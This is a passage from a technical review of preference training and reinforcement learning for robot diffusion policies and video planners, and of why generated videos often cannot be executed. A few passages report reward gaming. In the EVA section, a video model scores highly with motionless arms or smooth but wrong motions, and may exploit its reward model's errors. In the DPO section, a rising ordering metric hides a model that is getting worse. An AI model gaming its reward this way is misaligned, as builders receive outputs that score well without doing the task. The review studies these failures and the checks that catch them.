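| Second result | 0.55 | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.13 |

In the first result, the preferred sample has become easier to generate and the rejected one slightly harder, as intended. In the second, both have become harder to generate, but the loss is lower because it depends only on the gap between the two changes, and the rejected sample's error rose more.

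Training can easily make both the preferred and the rejected sample less likely. The reference model already has low error on samples like these, so the error on the preferred sample has little room to fall, while the error on the rejected one can rise without limit. The network uses the same parameters for both samples, and two grasps of one cup share most of their motion. An update that raises the error on the rejected grasp is therefore likely to raise it on the preferred one too. The probability that both lose may shift to motions that resemble neither grasp.

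The KL penalty in the derivation rules this out for the exact solution. In the practical loss, however, the reference appears only as two fixed numbers per pair. Shan and colleagues point out that these numbers shift the input to the curve $\sigma$ but do not directly limit the model's own errors. The model needs an anchor, a further term or constraint that keeps it close to behaviour known to be good.

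### Continuing to train on good examples

Shan and colleagues obtained their anchor by reversing the KL divergence. $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|p_{\text{ref}})$ is large when the new model generates things that the reference would not. $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\|p_\theta)$, the forward version, is large when the new model has become unlikely to generate things that the reference does. It splits into two parts:

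$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

The first part is a constant. The second rewards the model for giving high probability to the reference's outcomes, and the original training data can stand in for those. For a diffusion model, this comes down to the ordinary denoising loss, so the anchor amounts to continuing the original training alongside the preference training:

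$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \mu\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\,\big\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

In the worked example, suppose the error on the original data changes by the same amount as the error on the preferred sample. With $\mu = 1$, the first result has a total loss of 0.22 + 0.45 = 0.67, and the second has 0.13 + 0.55 = 0.68. This narrowly reverses their order, and a larger $\mu$ would widen the difference. Shan and colleagues' own version leaves out the reference errors and moves the anchor inside the curve $\sigma$, which makes $\mu$ easier to set.

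The tests of this method ran in simulation on policies that received numerical states instead of images, and a program supplied the preference labels. The table shows how much the success rate on three robot-arm tasks and the score on three walking or running tasks changed from before preference training to after.

| Task | Forward-KL anchor | Reference errors only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | +40% | +22% | −42% |
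| Open a drawer | +47% | +7% | −74% |
| Press a button | +59% | +61% | −100% |
| Walker | +75% | −89% | −95% |
| Hopper | +65% | −34% | −98% |
| Half-cheetah | +15% | −45% | −101% |

With the reference errors alone, preference training made all three moving robots perform worse than before. Shan and colleagues also tracked the errors during training on the drawer and Walker. Without the forward-KL anchor, the model ordered a growing share of pairs correctly, but its errors on both preferred and rejected samples rose. Anyone monitoring only that share would have thought training was going well, so it is worth plotting the error on preferred samples separately.

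The anchor was also essential for a walking robot. In *Preference Aligned Diffusion Planner for Quadrupedal Locomotion Control*, Yuan, Shang and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion planner on recordings of a single controller for the four-legged Unitree Go1. The planner could produce reasonable steps, but the robot often fell after a small disturbance because the recordings contained few recoveries. The researchers then ran the planner in simulation, compared segments of its motion and trained it to favour those whose states and actions were closer to those of one expert run, so nobody had to judge the motion.

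At a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, the share of bounding runs without a fall rose from 46.6% to 84.3%. The share reached 89.2% with labels computed from the simulator's reward. When Yuan and colleagues removed the anchor, the robot failed in all six combinations of gait and speed. The labels measured closeness to the expert, which only partly matches good walking. The average bounding speed fell from 0.78 to 0.72 metres per second, further from the commanded speed.

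### Folding clothes the way someone prefers

These experiments used preferences that a program could compute, but how to fold a pair of trousers is closer to a matter of taste. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Moletta, Welle and Kragic, February 2026) compared several preference losses on two real robot arms. The nine settings covered three kinds of garment, with three ways of folding each. In each setting, 60 demonstrations showed the preferred fold and 60 showed a fold that the user did not want. The reference policy had learned a third way of folding from 100 demonstrations.

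The comparison covered ordinary diffusion training on the preferred demonstrations, direct preference optimization, and three variants of it. Each policy folded the garment ten times and received partial credit for correct steps. Averaged over the nine settings, ordinary training scored 0.56 out of 1 and direct preference optimization scored 0.55. Direct preference optimization did worse than ordinary training in four settings, and on one way of folding sleeves it scored 0.35 while ordinary training scored 0.56.

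Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), one of the variants, averaged 0.66. It needs no pairs, because each demonstration is labelled good or bad and the loss compares the model with the reference on each one separately. In the second result of the worked example, the preferred sample's error has risen above the reference's, which lowers KTO's objective. With the same scale factor, and leaving out a term that recentres the scores, the objective (higher is better) averages 0.66 for the first result and 0.61 for the second, so it favours the model that improved. This may partly explain why KTO held up better without an imitation anchor.

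Moletta and colleagues proposed a further variant, RKO, which adds weights to KTO so that training concentrates on preferred and rejected demonstrations with similar camera images. It averaged 0.69 and beat ordinary training in all nine settings. With ten runs per policy, most of the individual differences could be due to chance, but the fact that they all favor RKO is better evidence. RKO still needs a reasonable amount of data, and it did worst of all the methods when trained with only 20 preferred demonstrations of folding trousers.

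The way the researchers chose which version of each model to test may have hurt direct preference optimization. They kept the version with the largest gap in implied score between preferred and rejected demonstrations, but as the worked example shows, a model that has become worse at both can also have a large gap.

The cloth experiments also qualify the exact solution above, which gives zero probability to any outcome the reference never generates. People demonstrated the preferred fold, so the training data contained behaviour that the reference had not learned. Preference pairs made entirely from the model's own samples cannot add a new behaviour this way.

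### When some labels are wrong

A tired rater may click on the wrong clip, and the ordinary loss is very sensitive to such mistakes. If the model's implied score is 5 points higher for the truly better clip, a correct label adds 0.007 to the loss and a reversed one adds 5.007, so one mistake can outweigh hundreds of correct labels.

Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, which also appeared in February, turn each comparison into a vote between 0 and 1. The vote $V_i$ is close to 1 if the model agrees with label $i$ and close to 0 if it disagrees. In simplified form, the loss for $N$ labels is

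$$L = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i - (1-\gamma)N\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest share of labels that the builder thinks could be wrong. With 100 labels and $\gamma = 0.3$, the loss is almost zero once the model agrees with 80 of them. Training then has little reason to satisfy the other 20, and a reversed label can cost at most one vote. RoDiF also adds up the log-probabilities of all the denoising steps that the policy took, which avoids the approximation with a single random noise level.

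Vatsa and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks that the policy could already complete in more than one way. They chose one way as the preferred one and reversed some of the labels at random.

| Task | Preferred behaviour before | After, correct labels | After, 30% reversed | Success before | Success after, 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass obstacles on the left | 20% | 88% | 84% | 78% | 84% |
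| Push the red block to the red target | 20% | 68% | 66% | 58% | 54% |
| Sort red before blue | 23% | 38% | 33% | 82% | 84% |
| Stack in a given order | 26% | 52% | 41% | 23% | 27% |
| Push a hollow box from inside | 82% | 90% | 86% | 5% | 8% |

The preferred behaviour became more common in every task, although it remained less common than the alternative in sorting. Success in the pushing task fell slightly, with and without reversed labels. In RoDiF, only the reference policy limits how far training can move the policy. On the obstacle task, the policy had collisions when this constraint was weak and kept its old behaviour when it was strong.

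The builder has to choose $\gamma$ without knowing how many labels are wrong. Vatsa and colleagues knew the true share of wrong labels and set $\gamma$ above it. On the obstacle task, a value below that share did not work. Random reversals are also easier to handle than real disagreement. If 40 of 100 guests want the cup's handle left free, a $\gamma$ of 0.4 would allow training to dismiss all 40 preferences as mistakes.

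### Rankings that a program can compute

A planner can also generate its own preference pairs when the desired property is measurable. *NeurRAFT* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) did this for a robot arm that must reach into shelves and drawers without hitting them. Its flow-matching planner generates eight arm positions, and a smooth curve connects them. For each training problem, the planner generated several paths and a program measured each one's clearance from obstacles. The path with the most clearance became the preferred sample, and the one with the least clearance, or the deepest collision, became the rejected one. The program discarded pairs whose clearances differed by less than a centimetre.

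The training loss is the preference loss plus the ordinary flow-matching loss on expert paths, so the anchor is again continued imitation. The program uses the same noise and flow time for all four errors in a pair to reduce chance variation. Continuing the imitation without the preference loss changed almost nothing, so the gains came from the comparisons.

Preference training helped more when the robot had fewer paths to choose from. On the hardest set of simulated problems, with one path per problem, success rose from 62.5% to 76.9%. When the planner generated five paths for each way of reaching the goal and a program picked one, success rose only from 89.4% to 93.6%. The share of collision-free paths rose from 58.6% to 76.9%, but the program needed only one good path and had usually found one before the preference training. On more than 500 problems with a real arm, average success rose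 from 79.7% to 86.0% in one version and from 73.8% to 86.8% in another.

DPDP, published in November, uses preference training to connect a planner to a policy. The planner generates the states that a simulated robot should pass through, and a diffusion-based inverse dynamics model generates the action for the first step. Several actions may lead to nearly the same next state, and the inverse dynamics model imitates the choices in the recorded data, good or bad. An and Zhou therefore drew preferred actions from a policy trained to choose high-value actions and rejected actions from one that only imitated the data. The labels are right only on average, since an individual preferred action can be worse than its rejected partner. Training again included continued imitation of the data to keep the model from drifting too far.

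On a set of maze tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, the average score rose from 81.2 to 85.7, mostly because the score on one large maze rose from 79.5 to 92.8. On ordinary walking and running tasks, the average rose only from 83.4 to 84.3, below the 88.8 that the value-seeking policy scored alone. An and Zhou also tried sampling several actions and picking the one with the highest estimated value. This worked well for walking but gave only modest gains in a second set of mazes, where retraining did better.

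### Reinforcement learning from a score

All of these methods trained models that output actions or paths, using examples already marked as preferred or rejected. A scorer that can rate any generated video makes it possible to train a video planner without such labels. *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) does this with a method called EVA. Generated arms often bend, stretch or jump between frames in ways the real arm cannot, and EVA was designed to reduce this.

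EVA starts from Chen and colleagues' Large Video Planner and first trains it further on video of the target robot. An inverse dynamics model then supplies the score. It takes a short window of frames around time $t$ and outputs the joint positions $q_t$ that the robot would need at that moment. The researchers trained this model on robot demonstrations and froze it before using it as part of the reward. On test data, it got all 14 values close to correct 98.6% of the time.

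From the sequence of joint positions, a program computes velocity, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes:

$$v_t = \frac{q_{t+1}-q_t}{\Delta t},\qquad a_t = \frac{v_{t+1}-v_t}{\Delta t},\qquad j_t = \frac{a_{t+1}-a_t}{\Delta t}$$

An error that a viewer might overlook can produce a very large jerk. Suppose one joint should stay still, but the model draws the arm 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) out of place in a single frame. With frames $\Delta t = 1/16$ of a second apart, as in most of the experiments, the computed velocity is 1.6 radians per second in one direction and then in the other, well within what the researchers' real arms can do. But the acceleration reaches 51 radians per second squared, and the jerk exceeds 1,200 radians per second cubed.

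The reward is the negative sum of four penalties:

$$R = -\big(0.5\,P_{\text{jerk}} + 0.25\,P_{\text{acc}} + 2\,P_{\text{vel. limit}} + P_{\text{acc. limit}}\big)$$

The first two apply to all motion. They grow with the square of the jerk or acceleration while it is small and in proportion to it beyond a threshold $\delta$, so that one bad frame does not dominate the total:

$$P(x) = \begin{cases}\tfrac12 x^2 & |x|\le\delta\\[0.5ex] \delta\,\big(|x|-\tfrac12\delta\big) & |x|>\delta\end{cases}$$

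The other two penalties are zero until the motion exceeds the robot's velocity or acceleration limit, and then grow with the square of the excess. In a test on three tasks, the success rate was 46.7% without EVA, 56.7% with only the limit penalties, 63.3% with only the smoothness penalties, and 68.3% with all four.

EVA turns these rewards into updates through group-relative reinforcement learning. The model generates several videos from the same image and instruction, and each video's reward counts only in comparison with the others:

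$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

EVA uses groups of eight videos, but this example uses four, with rewards of −2, −3, −4 and −7. Their mean is −4 and their standard deviation is 1.87, so the values of $\hat A_i$, called advantages, are 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. Training makes the denoising steps behind the first two videos more likely and those behind the fourth less likely, while the third has no effect. The model then generates a new group, and the process repeats.

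For this to work, each denoising step must have a probability, so the sampler adds fresh noise during training. The objective is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i\hat A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $G$ is the size of the group and $\rho_i$ is the probability of a step under the updated model divided by its probability when the video was generated. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, making a good step more than 0.1% more likely brings no further gain in that round. The KL term is the anchor. Here the model generates the training videos itself, so training measures its drift from the reference on what it actually produces.

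Training compares videos only within a group, so it needs no absolute standard, but this has drawbacks. If all four videos are bad, training still favours the least bad. And because the formula divides by the standard deviation, rewards of −4.02, −4.03, −4.04 and −4.07 give the same advantages as the original four rewards, even though the videos are practically equal.

### What EVA improved and what it cannot detect

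People rated videos for 210 prompts without knowing which model had made them. The researchers also ran the extracted commands on 21 simulated tasks, with 50 trials per task.

| | Before EVA | After EVA |
|---|---|---|
| Physically plausible arm motion | 70.5% | 91.4% |
| Plausible contact and object motion | 83.3% | 86.2% |
| Follows the instruction | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| All three, with the task shown completed | 68.1% | 83.8% |
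| Task completed when executed | 45.8% | 52.3% |

Arm motion improved most, which fits a reward computed from arm motion. The gain in executed tasks is about three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much smaller than the gain in the videos. Success rose in 18 of the 21 tasks and fell in one, stamping a seal, where successes dropped from 13 to 8. EVA also improved success on a real two-armed robot.

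A video model could learn to exploit errors in the inverse dynamics model that supplies its reward. To check for this, Wang and colleagues extracted commands with a second inverse dynamics model that was not used in training. Success rose from 43.5% to 49.7%, nearly the same gain as with the first model, so most of the improvement is in the videos themselves. The reward also seems to matter more than the algorithm. Ordinary supervised training with the same penalties added reached 50.3%, and the remaining two-point gap between the algorithms could be chance.

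EVA's reward can give very high scores to two kinds of failed video. A nearly motionless arm has almost no jerk and exceeds no limit, so a video in which the gripper hovers above the cup scores very well. So does a smooth motion that does the wrong thing, such as closing the gripper beside the cup. When training went on too long, the reward kept rising while the videos began to show static arms, wrong contacts and unrealistic arm shapes. Because the reward could not show when to stop, the researchers had to judge this themselves. They looked at videos from separate prompts during training and stopped once the arm's appearance and the progress on the task no longer improved.

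The reward measures feasibility, not preference, so a smooth grasp with the fingers in the water scores as well as a smooth grasp of the handle. A builder could add a preference scorer to the reward, such as the small network that Wu, Li and colleagues trained to reproduce a video judge's scores. Training would then push the generator towards the scorer's mistakes as well as its correct judgments, so the scorer would need the same kind of inspection.

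### When to train and when to select

Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same reward for both. On three simulated tasks, the original model succeeded 53.0% of the time with one video per plan. Generating four videos and executing the one with the highest reward raised this to 63.3%. EVA reached 65.0% with a single video. Smoothing the extracted commands without changing the video gave 51.7%, so smoothing alone could not correct the fault.

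The difference between 63.3% and 65.0% is too small to show whether training or best-of-four selection is better, so the choice depends on processor time. EVA's training for the simulated tasks took about six days on eight data-centre graphics processors. Suppose that generating one video takes three minutes on one such processor. Best-of-four selection then adds nine minutes per plan, and training uses less processor time overall after about 7,700 plans. A laboratory demonstration will never need that many, but a fleet of household robots could reach that number in a day. Training also shortens the wait for each plan if the robot cannot generate its candidates in parallel.

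Selection is better than training when preferences vary between requests. One guest may mention that the handle is oily, and the next may want it left free. A scorer that takes the instruction as input can handle each new preference immediately, whereas retraining for each request is impractical. Selection is also the only option when the builder can't change the model's parameters, as with a commercial video service.

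Retraining is more useful when the generator can produce the right behaviour but rarely does. If one draw in ten shows the robot gripping the handle, a set of eight draws includes a handle grasp 57% of the time. If preference training raises the share to four in ten, the set includes one 98% of the time. Raising the share much further would leave too little variety. If 99% of draws show a handle grasp, a set of eight includes a different grasp only 8% of the time, so a robot that relies on selection would usually have no alternative to choose when the handle is oily.

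Training therefore makes sense for what every user wants, such as arm motion the robot can follow and paths that avoid obstacles, while personal preferences can be left to selection. NeurRAFT's results support this division. Its training added little to success when the robot could already choose among many paths, but it raised the share of collision-free paths from 59% to 77%. That increase would give a preference scorer more usable paths to choose from.

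## Generated futures the robot cannot carry out

A guest may prefer the video in which the gripper takes the cup by its handle, but that choice has no effect if the robot cannot reproduce the motion. EVA uses the term "executability gap" for this mismatch between generated motion and what a real robot can execute. Its causes involve the image, depth, the robot's body and time.

| Where the failure arises | Cause | What to look for | Main remedies |
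|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Training rewards a good likeness of the whole frame, in which small objects and contacts count for little | Objects vanish, jump or change shape | Search among videos, or replan with a world model |
| Depth | A single camera view leaves distance uncertain | Often nothing in the video; the real hand stops short or goes too far | Stereo cameras, live correction of the approach |
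| Body | The generator has no explicit model of links, joints and limits | Links bend or stretch, or the extracted motion exceeds a limit | Rigidity and reach checks, training on executability |
| Time | Computing is slow, and each clip builds on the last | Jolts between action chunks, growing blur or colour changes | Computing during motion, fresh camera images |

### How two centimetres become a jolt

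Suppose a video at 10 frames per second shows a hand approaching the cup at 10 cm/s, or 1 cm per frame. In one frame the model draws the hand 2 cm too far forward, and in the next frame the hand is back on its path. Few viewers would notice, but the speed extracted from the video is off by the error $\delta$ divided by the time between frames:

$$\Delta v = \frac{\delta}{\Delta t} = \frac{2\text{ cm}}{0.1\text{ s}} = 20\text{ cm/s}$$

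The commanded speed jumps to 30 cm/s for a tenth of a second and then drops to −10 cm/s, so the robot lunges and reverses. That change is an acceleration of 4 m/s². A higher frame rate makes this worse. At 30 frames per second, the same 2 cm adds 60 cm/s to the speed and raises the acceleration to 36 m/s².

A speed limit can make this temporary error persist. If the robot executes each command as a movement relative to its current position and the controller caps speed at 25 cm/s, the hand advances 2.5 cm and then retreats 1 cm. Its net advance is 1.5 cm instead of 2 cm, and it stays half a centimetre short for the rest of the motion.

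Smoothing reduces the jolt. Comparing frames eight apart spreads the 2 cm over 0.8 seconds and lowers the extra speed to 2.5 cm/s, but it also removes quick movements that the task may need. Smoothing does not correct an error that is the same in every frame. If the hand is always 2 cm too far to the left, it moves smoothly and at the correct speeds, but the fingers close beside the handle instead of around it.

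### Objects that vanish, jump or change shape

In *RoboProbe*, Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026) generated 761 videos of robot tasks with five video models to find out how common such faults are. Two people labelled each video for five kinds of fault.

| Fault | In the cup example | Share of all videos | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the robot changes shape | The forearm bends | 75% | 56%, 92% |
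| An object moves without plausible contact | The cup rises before the fingers reach it | 41% | 20%, 80% |
| A rigid object changes shape | The handle melts into the cup | 36% | 24%, 58% |
| An object appears from nowhere, vanishes or duplicates | A second cup appears | 24% | 13%, 56% |
| Solid objects pass through each other | The fingers go through the side of the cup | 20% | 11%, 53% |

The three models built for robotics had fewer faults on average than the two general ones, but one of them, NVIDIA's Cosmos 2.5, had the highest rate of robot deformation.

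The training loss is part of the cause because it averages the error over the whole frame. A 20 by 20 pixel cup handle takes up 0.13% of a 640 by 480 image, so a model can lower its loss more by improving the tablecloth than the handle. *VAMPO* (2026) attributes small errors in object position and contact timing to the same mismatch between the loss and the task. The robot's policy can then amplify these errors.

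How much a fault in a generated video matters depends on what the robot copies from it. In one video that Dharmarajan and colleagues generated for Dream2Flow, a piece of bread turned into a stack of crackers and the tracking program lost it. In another, an extra green bowl appeared, and the robot dropped the bread on the bare table instead of into the real bowl. *Veo-Act* (2026) traces 21 of 28 failed simulated runs to generated videos that showed invented objects, the wrong target or a badly deformed hand.

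A builder can try to filter out faulty videos automatically. To check contact, RoboProbe tracks when the object starts to move, then shows a vision-language model close-ups of the gripper from just before that moment. Given one faulty and one sound video, RoboProbe's checks rank the faulty one as worse about 89% of the time, compared with 83% for Gemini 4 Argon given 16 frames. Selecting which frames the model sees helps most with brief faults. For solid objects passing through each other, choosing frames by geometry instead of at even intervals raised the accuracy of the same kind of Gemini check from 78% to 89%.

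Filtering also discards good videos. Each of RoboProbe's five checks flagged between 8% and 18% of recordings of real robots, which cannot show anything impossible. If these false alarms were independent, nearly half of all good videos would fail at least one check. A builder would probably rank videos by their scores on the checks, or reject only those with the worst scores.

### A hand that stops short

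A camera image records directions but not distances. A cup 8 cm wide at a distance of 80 cm looks exactly as wide as a 10 cm cup at 1 metre. To place a point in space, a program has to estimate its distance $Z$ and multiply:

$$X = Z\,\frac{u-u_0}{f}$$

Here $X$ is the sideways position, $u$ and $u_0$ are the horizontal pixel positions of the point and the image centre, and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If the handle is 80 cm away and the program estimates 76 cm, the hand stops 4 cm short, even if the grasp looked correct in the video. 1X's NEO robot sometimes misses objects for this reason.

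Errors in practice can be much larger. *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation* (2026) compares depth estimated from one image with depth from a stereo pair, which measures distance from the difference between two views. Across 500 starting scenes, the single-image estimate was off by 30% on average, even after a correction based on the robot's known position. With the best possible scale for each image, the error was still 17%, or about 14 cm at a distance of 80 cm.

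A stereo camera can measure depth in the real scene before the robot moves, but depth in the generated frames has to be estimated because no camera filmed them. In *Dream.exe*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this lowers the success rate. They recorded robot runs in a simulator, extracted the motion from the recordings and executed it again. With the simulator's true depth in every frame, 98.1% of the repeated runs succeeded, compared with 60.4% when only the initial scene had true depth and the rest was estimated. On tasks with two or more objects, such as putting one into another, the rate fell from 95.2% to 38.1%.

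The best video generator tested succeeded only 16.5% of the time with the same extraction method. Depth error is therefore a serious problem, but better depth alone would not make generated videos work as well as recordings.

Other systems differ in how often depth estimation causes failures. *NovaPlan* (2026) reports failure rates of 12.9% for depth estimation and 20.0% for tracking objects in three dimensions. In *Dex4D* (2026), depth estimation was reliable enough, and faulty videos were the only cause of planning failures. The results are hard to compare, partly because NovaPlan generates several videos and counts a video failure only when none of them is feasible, so a larger share of its failures comes from later stages.

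A robot can also correct its approach as it moves by comparing its real fingers with the real handle, instead of relying on the generated distance throughout. Transparent objects remain difficult even with two cameras. The robot in *StereoPolicy* (2026) hung up a glass cup in only 3 of 20 trials.

### Arms that bend and joints that cannot

Some errors in the robot's body are obvious once a person knows to look for them. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026) shows a humanoid that loses an arm and a two-finger gripper that turns into a hand. Other videos add an extra arm, change an arm's length or bend a joint the wrong way. A part that leaves the frame or passes behind an object is not a fault, so a judge has to follow the part over several frames.

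Smaller distortions call for measurement. Joints turn, but the rigid links between them should keep their shape. RoboProbe tracks points on each link and finds the rotation $R$ and shift $T$ that best carry them from a reference frame to the current one. It then measures what is left over:

$$r_i = \frac{\|R\,x_i + T - x_i(t)\|}{L}$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of point $i$ in the reference frame, $x_i(t)$ is its position in the current frame, and $L$ is the length of the link. For a rigid forearm, the values are near zero in any position. If points on a 30 cm forearm end up 3 cm from where they would be on a rigid forearm, their value is 0.1.

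A robot arm can also keep its shape throughout a generated video and still move in a way the real arm cannot. *GenVid2Robot* (2026) checks that the generated motion is geometrically rigid before using it, and the robot succeeded in 69 of 80 trials. In eight of the 11 failures, the motion passed this check, but the system refused to execute it because it would have taken the real arm to the edge of its reach, into a near-collision, or close to a position where it loses the ability to move in some direction.

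A builder should therefore calculate the joint positions for the whole path before the robot starts. If the calculation shows that the robot cannot follow the path, the robot can try another candidate future, approach from another side or move its base. The calculation identifies paths that exceed the robot's reach or speed, but it depends on the estimated distance to the cup.

### Acting on an old image

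While a model computes, the world keeps changing. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measures the delay in control steps:

$$d = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{computing time}}{\text{time per control step}} \right\rfloor$$

If a model takes 0.6 seconds to generate a plan and the robot receives 20 commands a second, the plan is based on an image that is already 12 steps old. If someone is sliding a cup at 10 cm/s, the cup will have moved 6 cm in that time.

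*World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) reports a total delay from camera to motion on the order of seconds. A robot that waits for each plan therefore keeps stopping and starting. The usual remedy is to compute the next action chunk while the robot executes the current one. This removes the pause, but the robot can jolt when it switches chunks if the new one does not fit what it has just done.

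Some methods adjust the new chunk during denoising so that it continues smoothly from the old one. VLASH instead gives the policy the position the arm will have reached when the chunk begins. Both approaches help with the arm's own motion, but the robot needs a newer image to locate the cup after the guest has moved it. A2C2 adds a small network that corrects each command using the latest observation, and *AHA-WAM* (2026) separates a slow video planner from a fast action model that keeps taking in new camera images. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* replaces an outdated forecast with a new one based on recent feedback and the commands already under way.

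Such corrections work as long as the old plan still makes sense. If the guest has picked up the cup, a fast controller following a plan to grasp it may reach for the guest's hand, so something has to cancel the plan.

### Errors that build up from clip to clip

Many video models produce only a few seconds at a time. Google's Veo 3.1 is limited to 8 seconds, according to Mei and colleagues. To generate a longer future, the model must continue from its own last frames. Quality then falls because, as *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) explains, the model continues only from clean recordings during training and never learns to continue from a slightly wrong picture.

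A simple model of the error $e_k$ after clip $k$ shows what can happen:

$$e_{k+1} = \lambda e_k + \varepsilon$$

Each clip adds a new error $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the old one by $\lambda$. Suppose each clip adds 2 mm of error to the cup's position. After ten clips, the total error is 2 cm if $\lambda = 1$ and more than 5 cm if $\lambda = 1.2$. If $\lambda = 0.8$, it never exceeds 1 cm, however many clips follow. Wu, Li and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why re-encoding the recent frames at regular intervals can keep errors bounded if the model tends to shrink old errors.

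*Rethinking Video Autoencoders for Interactive World Models* (2026) compares world models built on 12 different video compressors over 64 seconds of robot manipulation. The model using Wan 2.2's compressor had the best pictures at first but drifted fastest, and in one example its colours were visibly wrong by 48 seconds. A builder who tests only short clips could therefore choose the wrong model. However, a separate measure of how well a program could recover the robot's actions from the video hardly declined, so worse pictures do not always mean worse commands.

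Better memory and training both reduce drift. The memory method in *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) lowered a measure of visual error at frame 64 by about 12% compared with giving the model its full history. *Persistent Robot World Models* trains the model on its own continuations, so it learns to work from imperfect frames. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no remedy eliminates drift, which is worst in tasks with a lot of contact. A few millimetres decide whether a finger touches the cup, and the future in which it does has little in common with the one in which it misses. The simplest protection is to start each new clip from a real camera image, though this works only if the robot acts between clips.

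### Correcting a video with a world model

A flawed video may still contain a useful route. Ziakas, Bar and Russo (2026), in *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models*, use it as a suggestion and let an action-conditioned world model determine which motions are possible. Their method, GVP-WM, starts with an image of the current scene and an image of the goal. Wan 2.1 generates a video between the two, and an encoder turns its frames into compressed states $z_t^{\text{vid}}$. The planner then searches for states $z_t$ and actions $a_t$ together:

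$$\min_{z,\,a}\;\; \lambda_v\sum_t \left\| \frac{z_t}{\|z_t\|} - \frac{z_t^{\text{vid}}}{\|z_t^{\text{vid}}\|}\right\|^2 + \lambda_g\,\|z_T - z_{\text{goal}}\|^2 + \lambda_r\sum_t\|a_t\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$$

The three terms keep the plan close to the video, bring it to the goal and penalize large actions. The constraint requires each state to follow from the one before according to the world model $f$, which in practice also receives a few earlier states. At first the planner allows violations of this constraint, so the video guides the search. It then raises the penalty for violations each round until the plan satisfies the constraint. The robot executes the first step and plans again from its new position, still using the original video.

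Ziakas and colleagues tested GVP-WM on two simulated tasks, pushing a T-shaped block to a target and moving around a wall. They compared it with an inverse dynamics model that followed the same videos directly, and with a planner that searched through the same world model without any video. Each result comes from 50 trials.

| Success rate | Push block, 25 steps | Push block, 50 steps | Go around wall, 50 steps |
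|---|---|---|---|
| Search without video | 74% | 28% | 74% |
| Unadapted video: inverse dynamics | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Unadapted video: GVP-WM | 56% | 12% | 76% |
| Adapted video: inverse dynamics | 10% | 0% | 18% |
| Adapted video: GVP-WM | 80% | 30% | 90% |
| Expert recording: inverse dynamics | 52% | 18% | 100% |
| Expert recording: GVP-WM | 98% | 72% | 100% |

GVP-WM recovered workable plans from videos that were useless to the inverse dynamics model. Before the video model was adapted to these scenes, its videos had faults such as the block changing shape, the pusher passing through the block and, in the wall task, the moving agent appearing in two places at once. With these videos, GVP-WM did worse on the block task than a search that used no video. Removing the video from GVP-WM raised its success rate there from 56% to 68%, so a misleading video can be worse than none. After the video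 model was adapted with 100 demonstrations, GVP-WM did about as well as the search on the block task and better on the longer wall task. It also planned faster, taking 86 seconds per short block task compared with 277 for the search.

The researchers also blurred expert recordings by averaging every ten consecutive frames. On the short block task, this cut the inverse dynamics model's success rate from 52% to about 2%, while GVP-WM's fell only from 98% to 82%. Blur at least leaves the overall route intact, whereas an invented object or a changed shape can direct the planner towards the wrong state.

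When Ziakas and colleagues forced the plan to pass through the exact states in the adapted video and searched only for actions, success dropped to 12%, so the planner has to be free to depart from the video. This complicates preference alignment, because a person who approved a video of the handle grasp has not approved the corrected plan. A builder could decode the corrected states into images and score those as well.

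GVP-WM depends on its world model, which learned the block task from 18,500 recorded runs. If the real block slides differently than the world model predicts, GVP-WM will find a plan that is feasible only in the world model. Even when guided by expert recordings, it succeeded in only 36% of the 80-step block tasks, and it has not yet been tested on a real robot.

### Searching for videos with better physics

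GVP-WM needs a world model trained on actions. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, look for better videos without any action data. Their score, WMReward, uses V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from ordinary video to predict compressed features of hidden parts of a clip. It takes a few frames of a generated video, predicts the features of the next few, and compares them with the features of what the generator actually drew:

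$$S(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(1-\cos(\hat z_k, z_k)\big)$$

For each of $K$ overlapping windows, $\hat z_k$ is the prediction and $z_k$ is the result. If a cup vanishes halfway through the video, the features change in a way V-JEPA 2 did not predict, and the surprise $S$ rises. Lower surprise gives a higher reward.

The system can generate several videos and keep the least surprising one, or it can steer each video during denoising. To steer, it estimates the finished video $\hat x_0$ from the noisy one $x_t$ at each step and moves in the direction that raises the reward $r$:

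$$\nabla \log p^*_t(x_t) \approx \nabla \log p_t(x_t) + \lambda\,\nabla_{x_t} r\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big)$$

The first term on the right is the generator's ordinary direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering.

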